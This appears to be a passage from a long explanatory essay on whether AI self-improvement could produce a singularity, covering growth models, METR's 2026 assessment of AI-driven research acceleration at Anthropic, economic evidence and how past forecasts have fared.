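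Ord argues that growth at exactly A log A need not be an improbable coincidence, because the two factors could have separate causes. Suppose A is the number of AI researchers, and each contributes slightly more as the total grows because they learn from one another. If each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of the total, their combined contribution is proportional to A log A. In a discussion that Sandberg quotes, Kurzweil defended the same formula for the value of the internet, arguing that its value to each user rises only with the logarithm of the number of users. Ord admits that a little duplicated effort would push growth out of this narrow range, and he wouldn't give this argument much weight on its own.

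### The time around the loop

Ord also argues that self-improvement happens in steps, because an AI system has to finish designing and training its successor before the successor can start work. He compares this to a microphone 30 metres from its loudspeaker. The howl of feedback sounds continuous, but it builds up in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to cross the gap. In AI research the steps could last months or years.

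Suppose that r is 1.5 and k is 0.5, as before, but machines improve only once a year, so that each year's gain is 0.5A^1.5, where A is the level at the start of that year.

| Year | Continuous improvement | Yearly steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 16 | 4.3 |
| 4 | infinite | 8.8 |
| 6 | no value | 72 |
| 10 | no value | about 25 million |

At year four, capability is 8.8 instead of infinite. With half-yearly steps it would be about 18. Growth in yearly steps is still much faster than exponential, but capability always stays finite because only finitely many steps occur before any date and each adds a finite amount.

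Ord calls the time that one full round of the loop takes the generation time. If it has any minimum, even a second, there can be no singularity. If it keeps shrinking, there might be one, and he proves a theorem that gives the exact conditions. Let Tₙ be the duration of the nth loop and ΔAₙ the gain in capability from it. A singularity happens if and only if

- the loop times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … have a finite sum, and
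- the gains ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … have an infinite sum.

If the loop times have a finite sum and the gains have an infinite sum, infinitely many loops finish by a certain date, and together they take capability past every finite level. Both conditions are necessary. If the loop times have an infinite sum, only finitely many loops fit before any given date, so their total gain is finite. If the gains have a finite sum, capability has a ceiling however many loops there are.

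The two conditions are independent, so enormous gains can't make up for loop times that shrink too slowly. In one of Ord's two extreme cases, the nth loop takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. In the other, the nth loop takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. Only the second case has a singularity, because the loop times in the first add up to infinity.

These cases show that growth with a singularity can be much slower for years than growth without one. Suppose both begin with A = 1. After four loops, or slightly more than two years, A in the first case has 620 digits. In the second it is about 3, and it won't become infinite for another 98 years. The lack of a singularity in the first case would hardly matter to people living through it.

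Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, described a more realistic loop in 1985. Suppose that computers double in speed every two years and that AI takes over the work of improving them. Once the computers are twice as fast, the AI researchers running on them also work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on:

2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years

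Each loop doubles computing speed, so the gains add up to infinity, but all the loops together take only four years. Both of Ord's conditions therefore hold, and computing speed becomes infinite at the end of that time.

The roboticist Hans Moravec later found that the loop times can have a finite sum even if the speed doesn't double each time. The sum is finite if the nth generation of machines is n² times as fast as the first, but not if it is only n times as fast.

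Solomonoff's loop would fail when the doublings became too short to carry out. The eleventh would take about 17 hours and the twentieth about two minutes, and nobody could design, make and install a chip in two minutes. If each doubling instead took at least three months, the computers would be 32 times as fast after four years and 512 times as fast after five. Their speed would keep rising sixteenfold every year, which is extraordinarily fast, but this growth is exponential and would not reach infinity in a finite time.

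Solomonoff's full model also includes money. In Sandberg's restatement, the research community consists of a fixed number of people plus as many machines as the budget can buy, and computing power per dollar initially doubles every four years. If the first year's spending buys machines equal to the whole human community, the singularity comes after about four and a half years. It takes about 11 years if the spending buys a tenth as many machines, and about 21 if it buys a hundredth as many. A hundredfold cut in spending delays the singularity by less than two decades, but only because nothing in the model stops each round of improvement from taking less time than the last.

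Ord suggests that real generation times range from decades for a successor to the most advanced chip-printing machines, to months for a better way of training a model, to seconds for an improvement to the software that surrounds a model and guides its work. Fast improvements can't simply replace slow ones, because an AI that keeps rewriting the surrounding software will soon run out of useful changes unless the model itself improves.

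The same difficulty arises within a single loop. Suppose that people spend 80 days of a 100-day round of research thinking and programming, and the other 20 waiting for experiments. Machines that think a thousand times faster would cut the round to just over 20 days, making research about five times as fast. Even faster thinking would make almost no difference, because the experiments would still take 20 days.

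Forethought's workaround, in which better algorithms shorten training and experiments, would also reduce the 20 days. Ord accepts that this could speed up the loop substantially, but he thinks generation times are highly unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. He therefore expects that any intelligence explosion would be faster than exponential for a while without heading for infinity.

A shrinking doubling time shows only that growth is faster than exponential, not that it will become infinite in a finite time. Suppose some measure of AI grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If that pattern continued, the measure would grow about 310-fold in a year, but it would still be finite at every date. Doubling times can shrink towards zero just because each loop brings a larger gain. To judge whether growth could become infinite in a finite time, researchers would have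 to measure the generation time separately.

Even then they couldn't be sure, because, as Ord points out, both conditions concern the whole infinite series of loops, and no finite set of measurements is enough to determine whether such a series has a finite sum. Whether r is above or below 1 this year is some evidence for or against an explosion, but r could change later.

### Infinite on one scale only

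It is also unclear what A should measure. Suppose a machine attempts one task an hour and its reliability, the share of tasks it gets right, rises by one percentage point a year. Engineers often report the average time between failures instead, and that would grow without bound as reliability approached 100%, which would take a finite number of years.

| Year | Reliability | Average time between failures |
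| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 90% | 10 hours |
| 5 | 95% | 20 hours |
| 9 | 99% | 100 hours |
| 9.9 | 99.9% | 1,000 hours |
| 10 | 100% | infinite |

The second column is a straight line. The third is a hyperbola, 100/(10 − t), with a finite-time singularity in year ten. In that year the machine only stops making mistakes on tasks of this kind, which is not impossible, and it might still be unable to do anything else.

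Kendiukhov argues that infinite growth is the safest definition of the singularity, because a quantity that becomes infinite must have passed every other threshold on the way. This is true only of thresholds on the same scale, so the definition still requires deciding what to measure. For example, a machine could reach an infinite time between failures on routine programming without being more intelligent than a person in any broader sense.

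Physicists have had the same trouble. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole contained an infinity at the event horizon, the boundary from which nothing can escape. It took them decades to establish that the infinity came from his choice of coordinates and that only the one at the centre was a real feature of the theory. (As it happens, Kurzweil says that the metaphor in his own use of "singularity" is the event horizon and not a point of infinity.)

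Taking the logarithm of A doesn't change whether there is a singularity, because if A becomes infinite at a certain date, so does its logarithm. But it does change how fast growth appears. Felten's chess example relies on ratings, which are logarithms of playing strength. Under his rule, intelligence I grows roughly as T log T, which he calls barely more than linear. But if ratings for design ability are also logarithms, the underlying strength is e^I, and its percentage growth rate keeps rising forever. The same machines would be improving at a nearly steady pace on one scale and faster than exponentially on the other, with no singularity on either. Felten's argument against a singularity therefore holds on both scales, but his argument that progress would feel slow holds only if ratings are the scale that matters for what machines can do.

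### Acceleration inside an S-curve

Ord ends with a sequence of four phases that he finds plausible. At first people do all the research and AI improves exponentially at a human pace. As AI does more of the work, the generation time falls and growth becomes faster than exponential. Eventually the generation time can't fall any further, and growth becomes exponential again, but at a much faster rate. Finally AI approaches some ceiling, which might be well short of the limits of intelligence, and its progress levels off.

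Solomonoff's loop can illustrate all four if it has a minimum generation time and a ceiling. Suppose that people have been doubling AI capability every two years. From year zero, the first three loops take two years, one year and six months, and every later loop takes the minimum of three months. Each loop would double capability if there were no ceiling, but a ceiling at a million times the starting level slows growth as on a logistic curve.

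| Year | Capability | Phase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | Human-speed exponential |
| 3 | 4 | Acceleration |
| 3.75 | 16 | Acceleration ends |
| 5 | 512 | Faster exponential |
| 7 | 116,000 | Faster exponential, starting to slow |
| 7.75 | 512,000 | About half the ceiling |
| 10 | 998,000 | Levelling off |

The whole curve is S-shaped, so Modis could be right that growth must level off and Good could still be right that machines will improve faster and faster for a time. The curve's percentage growth rate rises eightfold before it falls, so it isn't a logistic curve, whose percentage growth rate falls from the start. A forecaster who fitted a logistic curve to the first three years could not use it to predict the acceleration.

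Most of the growth in this example comes after the acceleration ends. Capability rises sixteenfold while the loops are getting shorter and more than sixty-thousandfold afterwards. A forecaster who uses "singularity" for the period of acceleration would therefore place it early on the curve. The late stage is when growth levels off, and AI is far more capable than at the start but hardly improving.

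The numbers are invented, and the phases depend on Ord's explicit assumption that each loop multiplies capability by the same factor. If each loop added a fixed amount instead, the third phase would be a straight line. If the ceiling were 20 instead of a million, there would be almost no third phase, and the explosion would end soon after it began.

Neither a minimum generation time nor a ceiling would make the process slow by human standards. Ord notes that if automation only made research ten times as fast, without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress. He suggests that governments could require the leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training, because how long any acceleration lasts will depend largely on how far those times can fall.

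## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research and the economy

By 2026 AI systems were doing enough AI research that people could look for the feedback Good predicted. The best evidence comes from one company and is consistent with several very different futures.

One year of faster AI progress isn't enough to show whether the speed-up is one-off or compounding. Suppose a company's AI used to gain 10 points a year on some scale of capability, and last year it gained 20. If the company simply adopted a useful tool, the speed-up is one-off and the AI will keep gaining 20 points a year. If the better AI speeds up research again each year, the speed-up is compounding and the yearly gains will be 20, 40 and 80. To tell which is happening, we would need either more years of data or a measurement of how much each gain in capability adds to the speed of research.

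An economy-wide shift, like the transition from farming to industry that Hanson describes, would have to show up in national figures for output, productivity and wages, so progress inside one company, however great, could not establish that one had occurred.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence on AI research is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, the evaluator that measures time horizons. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training, staff numbers and the use of AI.

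Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale. This avoids some of the flattening seen when models get nearly everything right on a single test. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. When the evaluators changed their analysis, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. When they included models from all developers, it fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for this drop. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case Anthropic's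 own record is the better guide.

The result also depends on models that the public can't use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at released models could argue that there was a single jump, with the arrival of Claude Mythos, and no lasting change in pace. Adding the latest internal models makes that harder to argue, and raised an earlier estimate of about 1.7 to 1.9. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, a common name for the feedback loop.)

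METR's staff guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If that share applies to the full 0.9 increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the staff were confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not explain the change. They also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But they thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025, so AI may not have started the acceleration.

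Outsiders can't check the reasoning behind the 80%. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says the redactions covered a majority of the evidence its staff found most informative. Anthropic said it made them to avoid helping other developers. The redacted evidence might make the case stronger than the public part suggests, but METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

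Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public when the assessment appeared, so it had a reason to welcome a finding that its products are improving quickly. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out the timing and describes the assessment as commissioned by the company. According to Bot Mutiny, METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

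Anthropic also had a reason to prefer a lower number. One threshold in its safety policy is progress at twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause. In a public document in August, Anthropic said that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version expressed less certainty, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes 2, so the true figure could be on either side of it.

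### From twice the pace to superintelligence

Several forecasters brought their dates forward after the assessment. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that a doubling means researchers must have become far more than twice as productive. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Cotra starts from two sources of progress, better software and more computing power for training. Suppose that each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If computing power still contributes one unit, doubling the total from two to four requires three units from software, so software has to improve three times as fast. The increase can be smaller if software used to contribute more than half of the total. Cotra estimates that software has to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast, but uses a range of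 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up came from AI.

Researchers also need computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, and that the speed of software progress is proportional to the square root of each. If the amount of experimentation stays the same, progress two to three times as fast requires four to nine times as much labour. Because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, Cotra raises the present requirement to about ten times as much labour, which is equivalent to every researcher doing ten days' work in one day.

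Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain from their internal models. Such reports deserve some suspicion. In a trial that METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved greatly since then, but people may still misjudge how much AI speeds them up.

Cotra's extrapolation, which she calls naive, reaches superintelligence within a year if better AI speeds up AI development again and each speed-up leads to another. It assumes that the measured doubling is real and mostly due to AI, and that AI's help to researchers will keep growing fast enough to more than offset the increasing difficulty of the work.

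The same arithmetic gives a reason for doubt, because a tenfold increase in labour that only doubles progress suggests steeply diminishing returns. The table continues the example in which software and computing power previously contributed equally. It doesn't account for ideas getting harder to find, which would raise the figures in the last column.

| Overall pace | Software progress needed | Research labour needed |
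| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 |
| 4 | 7 | 49 |
| 8 | 15 | 225 |

To double the pace a second time, the company would need more than five times the research labour it has after the first doubling. If AI has already raised labour tenfold in a year or two, a further fivefold increase is plausible. But the extrapolation requires repeated increases of this size at shorter and shorter intervals.

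### Whether the loop can sustain itself

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a number for the kind of chain reaction Yudkowsky described. The number is above 1 when the effects of an improvement grow from one development cycle to the next. More money or better staff can speed up research without changing this number, so rapid progress doesn't show that it is above 1. The number can also pass 1 before anyone sees an acceleration. For example, if each improvement led to 1.05 others, the tenth round would be only about 63% larger than the starting one.

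Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out what would push the loop past this point. They ask when progress would keep speeding up even if a company stopped adding staff and computing power. Three effects matter:

- s: how much a 1% improvement in existing software changes the speed of further improvement, apart from any help from better AI
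- v: how much a 1% improvement in software raises AI capability
- u: how much a 1% rise in capability speeds up software research

All three are percentages, and acceleration sustains itself if

s + uv > 1

The total plays the same role as the returns exponent r in the last section. Suppose s and v are both 0.5. If u is 0.8, the total is 0.9 and progress gradually slows. If u is 1.2, the total is 1.1 and progress keeps speeding up. A fairly small change in how useful AI is to researchers can therefore change the outcome.

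Cunningham and colleagues then use the Epoch index to roughly estimate that each extra point of capability must raise research productivity by at least 15%. Based on engineers' reports of how much AI has helped them, they put the actual figure at about 9% since coding agents appeared, and they think it is rising. Compounded over ten points, a 9% gain per point would make research about 2.4 times as productive, while 15% would make it about four times as productive.

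The technology writer Ramez Naam is much more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, September 2026), he estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He cites the same model for his chart of the loop's strength, but 15% is only about 1.7 times 9%, so the larger gap must come from what he puts into the model and how he measures strength, not from a different theory of how the loop works.

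Naam thinks the loop is weak because real AI research is harder than benchmark tasks, and because even when AI does an impressive amount of work, progress speeds up much less. He adds that ideas get harder to find, so companies need exponentially more resources to keep up the same pace. He also saw no sign of runaway acceleration, and thought OpenAI's data showed a weak loop. Anthropic claimed in May that Claude wrote 80% of the code the company added to its products. That figure is impressive, but writing code is only part of research, and some of that code may have made little difference.

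METR's assessment, published about six weeks later, weakens one of these reasons, since progress does seem to have accelerated, at least at Anthropic. It hardly affects the complaint about benchmarks, because the finding concerns well-specified tasks. If Cotra is right that doubling the pace took ten times the labour, Naam was right about diminishing returns.

The new figures don't directly show whether the loop is above the threshold, because METR estimated a rate of progress, while the threshold is defined by the gain in productivity from each point of capability. As an illustration, suppose that Anthropic's index rose by 30 points in the year and that AI gave researchers no help at the start. A tenfold increase in labour would then be a gain of 8% per point, about half of what is needed. If research productivity instead means the speed of software progress, a gain of 2.5 to 3 times would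 be 3% or 4% per point, which is a quarter of the threshold or less and close to Naam's range.

The calculation is crude, and the figure at the end of the year could be much higher than the year's average. Still, the calculation shows that a doubling caused by AI is compatible with a loop that can't yet sustain itself. The company was also adding computing power, which a self-sustaining loop would not need.

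Two of the paper's authors list reasons why an acceleration might not last in a research note for METR (2026). Companies might run short of data, or of computing power for training models, running them or doing experiments. AI might also become very good at improving algorithms without improving at the rest of research. They don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. As Ord warned, even accurate measurements of the loop today would not show where it will end up.

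### Returns to software research

There is older evidence about how quickly ideas get harder to find. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, Forethought, 2025) examines how many times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. This is the ratio λ/β from the last section, which must be above 1 for automated research to keep speeding up.

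They explain this with a made-up example in which one AI researcher writes a paper a month, and the first doubling of efficiency takes two papers. The same hardware can then run two researchers. If the second doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months, so progress is slowing. If it takes only three papers, they need a month and a half. If each later doubling also took three-quarters as long as the one before, all the doublings, including the first, would fit into eight months.

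They relied for real figures mostly on the research group Epoch, which compared improvements in image-recognition software from 2012 to 2022 with the number of researchers in the field. Epoch's central estimate was 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. It also made rougher estimates for four other kinds of software. The last column below shows what each estimate would mean if AI took over all the research and the first doubling took 30 days.

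| Software | Doublings of efficiency per doubling of effort | Length of the tenth doubling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 143 days |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 17 days |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 5 days |
| Reinforcement learning (data needed) | 1.6 | 3 days |
| Logic-puzzle solvers | 3.5 | 8 hours |

Four of the five estimates are above 1, which favours an explosion. But the range for image recognition includes values below 1, and the number of researchers is a poor measure of effort if their quality or equipment changed. The image-recognition data also concern the computing power needed to train a system, whereas the example with papers depends on the computing power needed to run one. Progress could still be fast with a value below 1. Forethought calculates that with a value of 0.7 and a first doubling of one month, software would improve about thirtyfold in a little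 under a year before slowing further.

A more serious objection is that the researchers in these fields also had more and more computing power. If experiments contributed much of the progress, the figures overstate what extra researchers could do without more computing power. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well labour can replace computing power in research, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. In one version of their model, labour and computing power are good substitutes, but in the other, which allows for the growing size of experiments on the most advanced AI models, each is of little use without the other.

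It matters a great deal which is right. The table shows how much research would speed up if labour increased but experiments did not, assuming the two start out equally important. The middle row uses Cotra's assumption, and the other two are examples of weaker and stronger substitution (elasticities of 0.5 and 2).

| How well labour replaces experiments | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour |
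| --- | --- | --- |
| Poorly | 1.8 times as fast | 2 times |
| Moderately | 3.2 times | 32 times |
| Well | 4.3 times | 270 times |

In the top row, no number of AI researchers could make software progress more than twice as fast. Cotra infers from METR's assessment that software progress has already become 2.5 to 3 times as fast, which is some evidence against a bottleneck that tight. This evidence is not decisive, because Anthropic may also have been running more experiments.

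### Signs in the economy

The economist William Nordhaus looked for a much larger effect in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). By "singularity" he meant a point after which economic growth accelerates sharply because of computing and AI. If computers and software could replace workers easily enough, firms would keep accumulating this capital, output would grow faster and faster, and capital owners would receive a growing share of income.

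He turned this into tests that anyone could apply to national statistics, such as whether productivity growth was rising and whether capital was growing faster than output. Five of his seven tests went against an approaching singularity. The two in its favour were the rising share of income going to capital and the growing share of information technology in the capital stock. Even if those two trends continued, he thought the singularity was probably a century or more away. His data predate ChatGPT, so they don't show how today's AI has affected the economy.

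In a review of economic models of AI, Trammell and Korinek found that growth typically speeds up and labour's share of income falls when machines can replace workers more easily. Either sign alone would be weak evidence of a change of phase. Labour's share can fall for many other reasons, such as high profits in a few industries. Output can rise during an investment boom because building a data centre adds to it, even if the centre's AI never makes anyone more productive. Productivity is therefore a better test than total output.

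### When a good gets cheaper

The economist John Quiggin argued in *The singularity and the knife-edge* (John Q, 2005) that rapid progress in computing might never spread to the whole economy. He said the outcome depends on the elasticity of demand for computation, which measures how strongly demand responds to price. Computing's share of spending grows only if demand rises more than proportionally as the price falls.

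Suppose computing starts at 1% of all spending, total spending stays the same, and the price of computing halves every two years.

| Elasticity | Amount bought after one halving | Spending after one halving | Share of all spending after 20 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 0.71 times | 0.03% |
| 0.9 | 1.87 times | 0.93 times | 0.5% |
| 1 | 2 times | 1 time | 1% |
| 1.1 | 2.14 times | 1.07 times | 2% |
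| 1.5 | 2.83 times | 1.41 times | 32% |

A price that halves every two years means productivity growth of about 41% a year. An industry improving at this pace adds about 0.4 percentage points to growth in the whole economy if it accounts for 1% of spending. At 32% of spending, it would add about 13 points, which would be a new phase. With an elasticity of 0.5, the industry would improve just as quickly, but computing would become almost free and the rest of the economy would continue as before.

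Quiggin called this a knife-edge because steady growth continues only if the elasticity is very close to 1. But at 0.9 or 1.1, the share only halves or doubles in twenty years, so the economy could stay near steady growth for a long time. The elasticity could also change. People might want far more computation once it can do a new kind of work, and then want each further improvement less.

In November 2026, Quiggin added an introduction about AI to a piece from 2005. In *The singularity and the knife-edge* (Quiggin, 2026), he writes that if superintelligent agents become a reality, AI will grow so fast that it takes over the economy. Or AI might transform a few fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave others largely unchanged, in which case most of the money invested in data centres will be lost. He finds the second outcome a bit more plausible at the moment, citing a chart that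 shows spending on AI use has levelled off.

The revenue of AI companies points the other way. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that the combined revenue of the leading companies, leaving out Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold yearly rate in 2026. If AI was getting cheaper at the same time, demand must have been rising more than in proportion. (Some of the extra demand came from better models, though, so this isn't a clean measure of elasticity.)

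It also isn't clear that anything accelerated. Todd notes that OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so their combined revenue grows faster as Anthropic's share rises. If Anthropic has a tenth of the revenue and OpenAI's grows 3.5-fold, the total grows about 4.2-fold. Once Anthropic has half, the total grows about 6.8-fold, although neither company is growing faster than before.

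### How fast laboratories could fit a slow economy

METR could be right about Anthropic even if productivity across the economy grew at its usual pace. Suppose AI makes people 30% more productive at work that accounts for 5% of the economy. Total productivity would then rise by about 1.5%, or half a percentage point a year if firms take three years to adopt the tools. Productivity growth often varies by more than that from one year to the next for unrelated reasons.

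Faster progress in the laboratory may not even produce a gain of this size. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as improving AI algorithms, from the broad ones needed for most valuable work. The feedback loop needs only the narrow kind to continue. A company's AI could keep getting better at AI research while doing little for a hospital or a building site, at least until someone used it to develop AI with broader abilities.

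*The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026), which reprints Quiggin's review of Kurzweil's book, gives an example of uneven progress from 2005. His copy of the book took six weeks to arrive from America, about as long as a book would have taken to reach his great-grandfather by steamship. By then anyone with an internet connection could download shelves of books in minutes. Someone who worked online might have felt that technology was changing at an unprecedented speed, even though the post had hardly improved in a century.

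Useful technologies can take decades to affect national productivity figures. American factories began using electric motors in the 1880s, but most of the large productivity gains came in the 1920s, after owners had rebuilt their factories to suit the motors. AI could spread much faster, since companies can deliver it over the internet, but firms still have to reorganise their work around it. If superintelligence arrived within a year, as in Cotra's extrapolation, annual productivity figures might still look normal when it did.

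## How dated predictions have fared

Forecasters have predicted dates for human-level and superhuman machines since the 1960s, and some of those dates have passed. If the arrival of such machines were a predictable phase of technology, the better forecasters should have been roughly right about the dates, and their reasons should have held up.

### The early dates

Good wrote in 1965 that someone would more probably than not build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, but the miss was mild, because forecasts made at "more probably than not" should fail fairly often. He was closer on the method, since today's leading AI systems are large artificial neural networks, much as he expected.

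Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that the computing power needed for human-level AI would be available before 2010 if hardware kept improving at the same rate. He estimated that the brain performs about 10 trillion calculations per second, and supercomputers passed that speed in the early 2000s. Kurzweil's estimate is a thousand times higher, and the fastest supercomputer reached that speed in 2011. So the hardware arrived either before Moravec's deadline or about a year after it, unless neurons compute far more than both men assumed. But human-level AI didn't arrive with the hardware. In 1998 Moravec predicted human-level AI by 2040 and intelligence far beyond the human level by 2050.

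Vinge's range for superhuman intelligence, 2005 to 2030, has four years left. He was right that it wouldn't come before 2005. If it comes by 2030, he will also have been right about part of the reason, since he based his forecast on improving hardware and nobody could have trained today's models on the computers of 1993.

Kurzweil predicts human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity, which he describes as an irreversible transformation of human life, by 2045. Letters from Prometheus' *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025) points out that both predictions are fairly concrete. The first requires a machine to pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person by conversation, under detailed rules that Kurzweil published in 2002. The second requires people to merge with AI through brain implants with millions of channels.

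| Forecast | Main basis | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good, 1965: ultraintelligent machine probably by 2000 | Artificial neural networks | Failed |
| Moravec, 1988: enough computing power before 2010 | Hardware trend | Correct on his estimate of the brain, otherwise impossible to score |
| Vinge, 1993: superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Hardware trend | Open |
| Moravec, 1998: human-level AI by 2040 | Hardware trend | Open |
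| Kurzweil, 2005: human-level AI by 2029 | Hardware and brain research | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2005: singularity by 2045 | Ever-cheaper computing | Open, but computing is behind schedule |

Only one of the six predictions has clearly failed, mostly because the others have late deadlines or depend on a disputed number. Predictions about the years before those deadlines are a better test, and Kurzweil made many.

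### Kurzweil's checkpoints

Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 10^26 calculations per second by the mid-2040s, which by his estimate equals ten billion human brains. On that path, $1,000 should have bought about 10^16 calculations per second in 2023. According to Letters from Prometheus, the real figure in Kurzweil's own data was about a hundredth of that.

Computing power per dollar still rose about 40,000-fold in 23 years, doubling every eighteen months, counting from the 2.5 billion calculations per second that Kurzweil's formula gives for 2000. But the formula predicted a doubling time of 1.2 years in 2000 and less after that, so the growth continued without the predicted acceleration. If the doubling time stays at eighteen months, $1,000 will buy about 3 × 10^18 calculations per second in 2045, and it won't buy 10^26 until the 2080s. Letters from Prometheus expects even less by 2045, and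 notes that Kurzweil's 2024 sequel contains no numerical predictions of this kind.

The 2029 date has held up much better than the price forecast. AI companies didn't wait for $1,000 to buy enough computing power, because they were willing to spend billions. At 2023 prices, a billion dollars bought about 10^20 calculations per second, equal to ten thousand human brains by Kurzweil's estimate. If AI does reach human level by 2029, he will have been right about the date but wrong about what an ordinary computer could do by then, so his success wouldn't prove his method or justify trusting his date of 2045.

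Volunteers from the online forum LessWrong have also scored the predictions that Kurzweil made in 1999. They judged 42% of his 172 claims about 2009 true, 46% false, and the rest too vague. Of his 105 claims about 2019, they judged 24% true and 67% false. Many of the claims that had failed by 2012 had come true by 2020, so he was often right about the direction of change but expected it too soon.

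National productivity is a rougher check on whether technology as a whole is speeding up. It grew by 112% in the United States between 1950 and 1984, but by only 73% between 1985 and 2019. These figures end before the recent advances in AI, but they cover most of the period in which Kurzweil said change was accelerating.

### Forecasts of recent progress

Experts have mostly predicted dates that were too late. In polls of AI researchers from 2012 and 2013, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that human-level AI would arrive by some date between 2040 and 2050. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes a consistent shift towards earlier dates since then. According to the review, the results of such surveys depend on how researchers word the questions and who answers them.

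A consistent shift in one direction is itself a sign of poor forecasting. A forecaster who expects next year's estimate to be earlier than this year's should move this year's estimate now. Careful forecasters should therefore revise in either direction about equally often, and experts whose dates keep getting earlier have probably been reacting too slowly to new evidence.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the predictions made in a 2022 forecasting tournament. The 169 participants were experts in various fields and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records at predicting events such as elections and wars. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, as early as 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July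 2025. Across this question and three about AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average chance of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%.

Participants were far too optimistic about climate technology, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the actual figure was about 10,000.

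Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found the same pattern over the following eighteen months. The review includes Todd's own forecasts, which were more optimistic than most.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
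| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI by the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

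The largest surprise was in mathematics. In December 2024 more than a thousand AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, and their median answer was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of those problems, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) had been more optimistic, giving a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or help substantially, by 2040. Even that forecast did not make 2026 likely, since a steady chance of about 6% a year would produce 60% by 2040. Todd had given a 7% chance of a solution by the end of 2027.

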